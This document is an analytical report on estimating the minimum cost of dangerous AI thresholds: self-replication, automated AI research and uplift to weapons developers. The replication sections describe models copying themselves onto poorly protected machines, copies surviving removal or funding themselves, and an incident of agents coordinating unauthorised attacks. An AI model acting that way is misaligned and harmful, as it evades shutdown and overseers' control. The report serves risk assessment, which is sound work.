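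Outside experts also doubt that the copying could go unnoticed. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that a full language model is much harder to move around than a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate at all. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) likewise expects that the covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms could change this.

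File size is a weaker obstacle to replication than it sounds. The files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B total about 119 gigabytes and take 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Air and colleagues say that companies working with AI routinely move files of this size. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes.

Some AI agents can attack real systems. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes an incident in which agents inside OpenAI set up a message board, shared what they had found and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. This weakens the objection for the strongest models. But those agents were running on the computers of one of the world's largest AI companies, so the incident is very limited evidence of what a 27-billion-parameter model could do on one rented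 chip.

### What a lasting population needs

A system that can copy itself may still be unable to survive for long. According to Air and colleagues' summary, METR's 2024 analysis of what it called rogue replication treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. If a system copies itself once and both copies stop running the next day, it meets Pan and colleagues' definition of self-replication but is not a threat of this kind.

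Crawley and Tanaka give a simple condition for survival. Suppose that in each period every copy makes one attempt to spread. Let q be the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ the number of copies that a success adds, and μ the share of existing copies lost in the period. A population of N copies then changes by

N × (κq − μ)

per period. It grows if κq is greater than μ and shrinks if it is smaller. In other words, the average copy has to produce more than one successor before somebody removes it.

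In Palisade's laboratory, q was about a third for Qwen3.6-27B, κ was 1 and nobody was removing copies, so growth was guaranteed. Outside the laboratory, q and κ would both be worse. Suppose that half of all copies disappear within ten days, which matches the detection time cited by Air and colleagues. To keep their number steady, each copy then has to find, enter and set up a new machine about once every two weeks. No experiment has tested whether a small model can do that. Copies could also disappear much faster, because an expensive chip running at full load is easier to notice than an ordinary intrusion.

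Small changes in these numbers greatly change the projected number of copies. The Decoder describes a public simulator in which Palisade extrapolated its results to an unlimited supply of targets, and the simulated Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The figure also assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus, but the model that Opus actually installed had a success rate of 19%. If each copy makes one attempt every 50 minutes and none are lost, one copy becomes about 5,000 in twelve hours at a success rate of 81%, but only about 12 at 19%. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a replicator on household devices to double only every few days.

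Cooperation could make population growth depend on the number of copies, because the chance of success may rise as more copies share discoveries and divide up the work. Take an invented case in which 5% of copies disappear each period and a success adds one new copy for each existing one. A group of 10 succeeds 2% of the time, so it shrinks by 3% per period on average. A group of 1,000 succeeds 10% of the time, so it grows by 5% on average. Between these two sizes is a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it keeps growing, even though the individual copies are no more capable.

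If such a critical size exists, the cost of a lasting population is the cost of starting that many copies at once. For 1,000 copies on one A100 each, that is $1,000 to $2,000 an hour, compared with $1 to $2 for a single copy. Tests on single copies would miss the danger. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a toy and do not claim that it predicts real numbers. It assumes that the share of copies lost stays constant as the population grows, which seems to favor the replicator, since a thousand intrusions attract more attention than ten.

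### Who pays for the copies

A person who wants the copies running can pay for them. At Palisade's prices, 100 copies cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day, which a criminal gang could afford but would find hard to keep up for years. The copies last as long as the money does, and an investigator can trace the payments.

The copies might instead pay for themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a system that earns and spends enough to keep operating without a human sponsor and moves between hosts so that it is hard to shut down. Each copy on a rented A100 would have to earn $24 to $48 a day before it could fund a new one. It would also need an account with a cloud provider. In RepliBench, models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but none passed the identity check for opening a cloud account. A human accomplice could pass the check for them, but the replication would then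 no longer be fully autonomous.

If the copies run on stolen machines, the machines' owners pay to run them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a prototype worm that works this way, using the chips it has taken over to run an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100. Whoever releases such a worm pays only for the first copy, so the minimum cost is a few dollars whether there is one copy or ten thousand.

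However, ten thousand copies still need ten thousand suitable chips within reach. For this threshold, the minimum cost in dollars can therefore be completely unrelated to the minimum number of chips. A government can use the dollar figure to judge how easily someone could start the replication. How far the model could then spread depends on how many poorly protected machines can run it, and that number would jump if Zhou and Freeman are right about household devices.

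### Why companies dropped the threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI both used to treat replication as a danger threshold in its own right. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, originally listed it as a trigger for a stricter level called ASL-3. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 of the policy in 2024 turned it into a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and version 3.0 in 2026 removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once treated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. Version 2 of the framework moved replication from the tracked categories to a research category that no longer delays a release.

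Air and colleagues do not report the companies' reasons. It seems unlikely that Anthropic made its first change because a model had reached the threshold, since Claude Opus 4, released the following year, succeeded in only 6% of Palisade's attempts. A better explanation may be that a model's ability to copy itself is a poor guide to harm. Live Science mentions a 2025 study that argued that a system's autonomy, persistence, goals and access to tools matter much more than whether it can start another copy of itself.

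That argument is sound for the copying step, but not for the full ability that Kinniment and colleagues defined, which includes earning money and adapting. The UK AI Security Institute still tests for replication as a warning sign that AI systems could escape human control. According to Air and colleagues, the institute reported in December 2025 that measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, and that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate.

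The changes also affect estimates of minimum cost, because anyone who takes the list of dangerous abilities from company policies would have included replication in 2023 and would leave it out now. The estimate may therefore have gone up while replication became much cheaper.

### Which costs the evidence bounds

If the threshold is the ability to make a working copy on a weakly defended machine with a suitable chip, the current minimum cost is known quite well. Models that can do this are already public, so nobody has to train one, and running one costs a dollar or two an hour. If there were no open-weight models, training one with the methods Alibaba used would take at most about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That bound depends on the assumptions behind the table and on any help larger models gave. Because the models are already public, limits on new training runs come too late to keep AI from reaching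 this threshold.

A system that can sustain a lasting population of copies costs at least as much as one that can make a single copy, but the experiments do not show how much more. If only better supporting software is missing, the cost might be close to that of Qwen3.6-27B, but it might also be a hundred times higher. Barnett notes that a system can spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm, so a definition that requires both could raise the minimum further.

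A better estimate would need a test in which the system finds its own targets, earns enough to cover its costs and survives for weeks while people try to remove it. The AI Security Institute names realistic end-to-end tests as a direction for future research. Researchers can build private networks for such tests, but nobody can responsibly run them on the open internet. The first firm upper bound on the cost of a lasting population may therefore come from an accident or a crime.

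## Automation of AI research as the threshold

A system that automates AI research can count as dangerous even if it does no direct harm, because it may build a system that does. Automated research is especially worrying because it may speed itself up. If it produces a more efficient model, the same chips can run more copies of that model, and those copies can finish the next round of research sooner. This might leave a government with only months of warning when it had planned for years.

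Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

### Assisting, replacing and accelerating

Automating AI research can mean that AI assists researchers, replaces them, or speeds up progress by some stated factor. Company policies mix these definitions. The table paraphrases the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026.

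| Company | Assisting | Replacing | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A research agent better than any human scientist | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | No threshold | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
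| Anthropic | No threshold | Could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost | Two years of progress in one year |

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* applies its safeguards once AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate" AI development, a looser test that could cover either of the last two columns.

Assistance is by far the cheapest of the three. Alphabet says that AI already generates half of the new code at Google, and anyone can rent or download a capable coding model, so the current minimum cost is close to zero.

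The thresholds for replacing researchers include a condition about price. For example, a system that does everything a Google team does, but at ten times the cost, doesn't meet Google DeepMind's threshold. A state that badly wanted such a system might pay anyway, so a minimum cost estimate should drop the condition and count the running cost separately. The thresholds also differ in the level of skill they require. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the threshold at an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and its current policy sets it at the whole research staff. The minimum cost of a model that meets the old definition could be much lower than that of one that meets the new definition, and can't be higher.

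Acceleration is harder to turn into a cost because it depends on the organisation as well as the model. Anthropic's pace depends on its staff, chips and unpublished methods. Acceleration is also relative to a baseline, so a three-person team that doubles its pace with a free coding model may still be thousands of times slower than Anthropic. For a small project, the absolute pace of research matters far more than the speed-up.

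### Why doubled progress takes more than doubled labour

"Doubling" could refer to researchers' productivity or to progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic clarified in an update to its policy that it means capabilities. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the difference is large. Cotra works at METR, the evaluation group from the replication tests, but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

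The argument has three steps.

1. Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose that each contributes half of the usual progress. If growth in training compute stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays fixed, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
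3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic today is ten times.

This estimate is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally, but such reports are weak evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

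METR's (2026) controlled experiments with software developers probably underestimated the speed-up from AI, because they were missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. Counting code avoids this problem but assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) uses this method to argue that researchers at Anthropic are more than twice as productive, based on an eightfold rise in the code merged there per day, but others at METR disagree.

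### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

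METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The result is sensitive to the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may also have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that this explanation fails once unreleased internal models are included.

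METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, that would be 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found an earlier acceleration across the industry on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new kind of model could have sped up progress even if AI had done none of the research.

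Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers only tasks with clear answers, which many research tasks lack.

Even with these doubts, the assessment distinguishes speeding up AI research from replacing the people who do it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. If the pace of progress has nearly doubled anyway, a company can reach the acceleration threshold while people still do essential work. Full automation, which nobody has demonstrated, could cost much more than Anthropic's speed-up.

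### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its acceleration threshold. The company said it based this decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies should the company "observe or expect" a doubling that AI plausibly did much to cause. Including expectations makes sense for safety because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research is finished, so a company that waits for them may add safeguards too late.

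The day before the filing, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerned the company's expected progress rather than a single model.

The observed acceleration was already close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that it was below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

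Cotra concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. But the estimate is 1.9, and its interval extends well above and below 2, so the data are consistent with Anthropic having crossed it or not.

The filing provides no new upper bound on the minimum cost, because Anthropic based its decision on systems it expects to have. The filing doesn't identify those systems or state how much they will speed up research. Even if the doubling has already happened, it shows only that the minimum cost is no more than that of Anthropic's entire research effort, which includes staff, unpublished methods and a huge number of chips that a small project doesn't have.

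### The three parts of the cost

A project that starts with nothing and wants an automated AI research programme has to pay for three things:

total cost = training the first capable model + running enough copies + the experiments those copies need

In the earlier notation, the first part is C(A) and the other two belong to k.

Using a released or stolen model removes the cost of training. Estimates of the cost of experiments differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and in a small project, experiments can cost more than the other two parts of the total.

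### How many copies fit on 16 chips

Suppose better training methods produce a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 that, unlike R1, can replace a human AI researcher. A project runs it on 16 H100s, the cluster from the earlier examples.

1. R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 of the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 609.
2. All the copies can share one set of parameters. Each needs its own memory only for the text it is working on, at about 70 kilobytes per token for R1's design. A copy with 100,000 tokens of code, notes and results needs 7 gigabytes.
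3. Dividing 609 by 7 gives 87 copies.
4. To produce the next token for every copy, each chip has to read nearly everything in its memory. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to do this at full speed, or 48 at half speed, which is a more realistic assumption. Each copy then produces about 21 tokens a second, or 75,000 an hour.
5. Together, the copies produce about 6.5 million tokens an hour.

Barak estimated that matching one human worker would take 100,000 to a million inferences an hour. By that measure, the cluster does the work of 6 to 65 people at any moment. Because it runs 168 hours a week instead of 40, it is equivalent to roughly 27 to 270 full-time workers. Renting the cluster costs about $44 an hour, or $380,000 a year, which is less than many AI researchers earn.

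The number of copies depends heavily on memory. If each needs only 10,000 tokens of text, 870 copies fit. If the model is twice as large, its parameters no longer fit on the cluster at one byte each, so no copies can run. The calculation also leaves out communication between chips and the time needed to read new material, so real output would be lower.

Eighty-seven copies of one model are also less useful than a diverse team of 87, because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. They aren't equivalent to one researcher working 87 times as fast, either. Cotra stresses this difference and points out that even a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

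A company with 100,000 such chips could run about 540,000 copies in the same way. A company that has just trained a frontier model would therefore have little trouble running enough copies. Sixteen chips would be enough to run a small research group, but would leave no capacity for its experiments.

### The dispute over experiments

AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. If small models are enough for a reliable comparison, a project can test hundreds of ideas cheaply. If an idea's benefit appears only at large scale, the project needs a large cluster even if its researchers cost nothing.

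Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab, which studies existential risks, defended the second view in a 2025 study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They distinguished advances that help models of every size from "compute-dependent" advances, which help mainly large ones. The largest past advances, including the transformer, were compute-dependent, and the researchers concluded that developing them had required large amounts of compute.

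Experiments with small language models also tested the distinction between changes that help at every model size and changes whose benefit depends on compute. Together, the changes that help at every size gave an improvement equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute. The compute-dependent changes made the smallest models worse. A laboratory that could afford to train only such small models might try one of these changes, see a bad result and abandon it.

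However, an idea that is useful at large scale can take little compute to discover. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, estimates that training its largest model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, over three and a half days on eight chips. 16 H100s could perform that much computation in about 24 minutes. Failed attempts must have added to the total, but even a hundred times as much compute would take the same 16 H100s less than two days. The transformer beat its rivals at translation at this scale, long before anyone built a large language model with it.

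In the XLab results, the compute-dependent changes did better as the models grew. This suggests that a laboratory could get around the problem by testing an idea at several small model sizes and looking for a trend, although extrapolating from tiny models is risky.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading models and estimated the compute that researchers had used to develop each one. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, and half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. But among improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

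Both studies examine past advances made by people. Human researchers at rich companies had little reason to limit their experiments, so their records may overstate how much experimentation was necessary. On the other hand, counting improvements gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so the half that needed more compute could account for most of the progress.

Economic data haven't settled the matter either. Whitfill and Wu used figures from four AI companies in 2025 to estimate whether research labour can substitute for compute. They found that it can in one version of their model, but not in another that assumes useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

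### Why the answer affects compounding

Whether automated research speeds itself up also depends on which side of the dispute is right. Suppose a better method doubles the number of copies the same chips can run, and finding the next such method takes 1.5 times as much research.

If research speed depends only on the number of copies, each new method takes 75% (1.5/2) as long to find as the last one. If the first method takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third about 7, so progress keeps accelerating.

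Now suppose that experiments matter too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If R&D compute (the chips that run experiments) stays fixed, doubling the number of copies speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The next method then takes 1.5/1.46, or about 1.02, times as long, so progress gradually slows.

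If the new method also halves the compute that each experiment needs, the cluster can run twice as many experiments, so research doubles in speed and the acceleration returns. People who expect rapid progress from software alone are implicitly assuming that more efficient methods also reduce the compute needed for experiments. The opposing assumption is that useful experiments have to grow as the models improve, which would cancel the saving.

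Tadepalli applies the same model to Anthropic. A company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra compute is counted. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

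Suppose that a company's pace of software progress has tripled. If the whole increase came from labour, AI must have multiplied labour by 7.4, since 7.4^0.55 is about 3. If the company also quadrupled its R&D compute, AI need only have multiplied labour by 2.4. A small project that stole the company's AI but couldn't expand its own cluster would then speed up its software progress by a factor of only 1.6.

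The missing information is how AI companies divide their chips between training, experiments and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI. If several companies published those figures regularly, the dispute would narrow considerably.

### What a small or secret project would need

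The next table shows the cost of experiments in three hypothetical year-long research programmes, at the speed and price used earlier. All three programmes use the 87 copies from the earlier example, which need 16 H100s and about $380,000 in rent. The table excludes that rent.

| Experiments needed in a year | Total compute | Additional H100s | Additional rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 small tests of 10^21 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 16 | $380,000 |
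| 100 tests at a tenth of R1's training compute | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,280 | $31 million |
| 10 tests of 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | $770 million |

If small tests are enough, the whole project fits on 32 chips and costs under $800,000 in rent. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, inspectors could easily miss a project of that size. They might find the middle one, which needs about 1,300 chips, and would probably find the largest, which needs more than 32,000.

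The cost of the first model matters most when experiments are cheap. Suppose training the model takes 10^25 FLOP, which costs $7.7 million. If the experiments are only the small tests, training costs 20 times as much as they do, so keeping the model's parameters secret would protect against small projects by making them pay for training. If the experiments take 10^27 FLOP, training adds only 1% to their cost, so a small project that got the model for free would still be far from its goal.

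A small project could run the middle programme on 16 chips, but that would take 80 years. Waiting for others to publish their results is much faster. A project that copies proven methods doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments behind them, so open research lowers the third part of the cost even if every useful experiment is enormous.

The need for large experiments also offers little protection against a secret project inside a large organisation. A company or state that already has 32,000 chips only has to hide what some of them are doing, and inspectors couldn't detect this by counting chips.

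## Help to weapons developers as the threshold

A system can help someone make a weapon without copying itself, doing research alone or taking any action. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more the person can do with the system than without it, so testers have to measure the two together. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers who study human performance use the word for any improvement, while safety researchers use it mainly for improvements that might create or worsen a risk.

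Uplift can be a ratio or a difference, and the two measures can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. If AI raises a group's success rate from 1% to 5%, the uplift is fivefold, or 4 percentage points. An increase from 40% to 80% is twofold, but it is 40 percentage points.

### Novices, experts and states

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview defines two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It meets the higher level, CB-2, if it can significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert members with new weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

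Read literally, CB-2 already covers many models, because they make expert teams more productive in general. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it means a much larger change, like giving the team constant access to a world-leading expert.

Neither level is about states. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that states gain less in relative terms because they already have experts and laboratories, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. A state can also afford a far more expensive model than a lone novice can, so a high minimum cost would protect least against states, which have the most resources.

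Meeting CB-2 isn't necessarily more expensive than meeting CB-1, even though CB-2 looks stricter. A specialised design model might greatly help an expert team but be useless to a novice who can't interpret its output.

### The missing part

Take an invented case in which a weapons project succeeds only if its members have the right knowledge, enough practical skill, and access to equipment and materials. If the three are independent,

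chance of success = knowledge × skill × access

where each factor is the chance that the project has enough of it. Suppose that a model raises the knowledge factor to 0.9 for anyone who uses it.

| Person | Knowledge without AI | Skill | Access | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| Laboratory worker from another field | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2% | 64.8% |
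| Expert in the field | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 64.8% |

The threshold can be cheap to reach because the model has to supply only one of the things needed to develop a weapon. The weapons developer supplies the intent, physical work and equipment, and also notices when something has gone wrong.

This arithmetic also makes the threshold hard to place, because uplift depends on what else the user lacks. The same model gives the expert no uplift and gives both the novice and the laboratory worker a ninefold uplift, which is a gain of 0.4 percentage points for the novice and 57.6 for the laboratory worker.

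Weapons developers have failed before because they lacked knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily on biological weapons in the 1990s, but the anthrax it produced was harmless, and its members didn't realise this. An adviser who could have told them would have helped them more than another million dollars.

Uplift in a test also doesn't translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This makes sense if many people who could cause an outbreak are not novices, or if novices would still fail for other reasons.

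### Planning and computer trials

Early trials found little evidence that AI helped. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage compared with using the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

Anthropic got a different result with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. With a control score of 25%, the reported 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4 corresponds to about 63%. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source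 of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic adds that plans made with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures, but calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out laboratory skill, materials and persistence.

Anthropic chose a fivefold uplift as the sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object that five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if scores cannot exceed 100%. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, publish the grading rubric or explain where the factor of five came from.

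If the scale stops at 100%, the maximum uplift was fourfold, and no model could have reached the fivefold threshold. Opus 4 closed about half of the gap between the control group and a perfect score, which sounds much more serious than "half of the threshold". The ratio also depends on the control group. If Anthropic had recruited people who scored 12% without AI and 63% with it, the same model would have exceeded fivefold uplift.

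Ho and Berg still think that Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards, because the tests could not rule the danger out. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that companies usually don't explain how a test result translates into uplift. For instance, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain what result would have changed that judgement.

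*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger effect in a larger trial on computer tasks. Its 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, attempted eight sets of questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat the experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed.

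The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. This suggests that the novices used the models poorly, so practice or better software could raise uplift without further training of the models. But some of the tasks were multiple-choice questions, and none required physical laboratory work.

### Laboratory trials

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. It was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work.

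The largest public test of this is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

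Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

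The pooled estimate makes a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show why the uplift was small. One possible explanation is that the tasks depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and struggle to put into words. If so, improving the written advice would not have helped much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and found a simpler cause, which was that the models often gave wrong advice. In one task, 60 participants with AI got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 tried a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a success rate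 of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted.

If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the choice required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions.

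Other evidence suggests that inexperience is a weaker barrier than it seems. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. In a small Anthropic pilot in 2024, the model gave no measurable uplift, but all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The protocols were basic, so the pilot is weak evidence about harder work.

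These trials also gave participants a laboratory, so the access factor in the earlier equation was 1. The trials therefore measured help with knowledge and skill, but not how many real attackers would fail for lack of equipment. On the other hand, a determined attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks.

### Help for experts

Published laboratory trials have focused on novices, although the earlier table suggests that skilled people can gain far more. The evidence about experts comes mostly from interviews and planning exercises.

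Anthropic had one specialist question Claude Opus 4 over two days. The specialist concluded that the model was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3, meaning that its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic would have considered it a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts had given the model a 4.

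In a separate exercise, people with biology doctorates used Mythos Preview to construct catastrophic scenarios. All their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas experienced specialists consistently produced largely feasible plans. The model combined published results well but was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5, does not reach CB-2 either, but described this judgement as much less clear than the previous one. The company thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Some experimental evidence also points to growing capability. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a laboratory protocol over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a mechanism that was new to the protocol.

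Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that raised concerns about weapons. A threshold that covers only novices would miss expert users like these.

### Open-weight models and the price of advice

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous an open-weight model could become if malicious users modified it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI then placed below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, it was at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available.

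OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5.8 million at the earlier rental price. In 2025, a developer could therefore train a model somewhat less capable than o3 for a few million dollars, not counting research and failed attempts.

The best open-weight models have improved a lot since then and now trail the leading companies' models by months. They are probably at least as capable overall as the models that Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave their participants in 2025, though not necessarily in biology. There is little public evidence about their ability in biology. When Ho and Berg looked in June 2025, they found no published information on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested their models for biological risks.

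The minimum training cost for whatever uplift a mid-2025 model provides is therefore probably already zero. Advice also takes very little inference. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Renting 16 H100s to run a large open-weight model privately for all 39 sessions would cost about $6,800, and most of that capacity would go unused.

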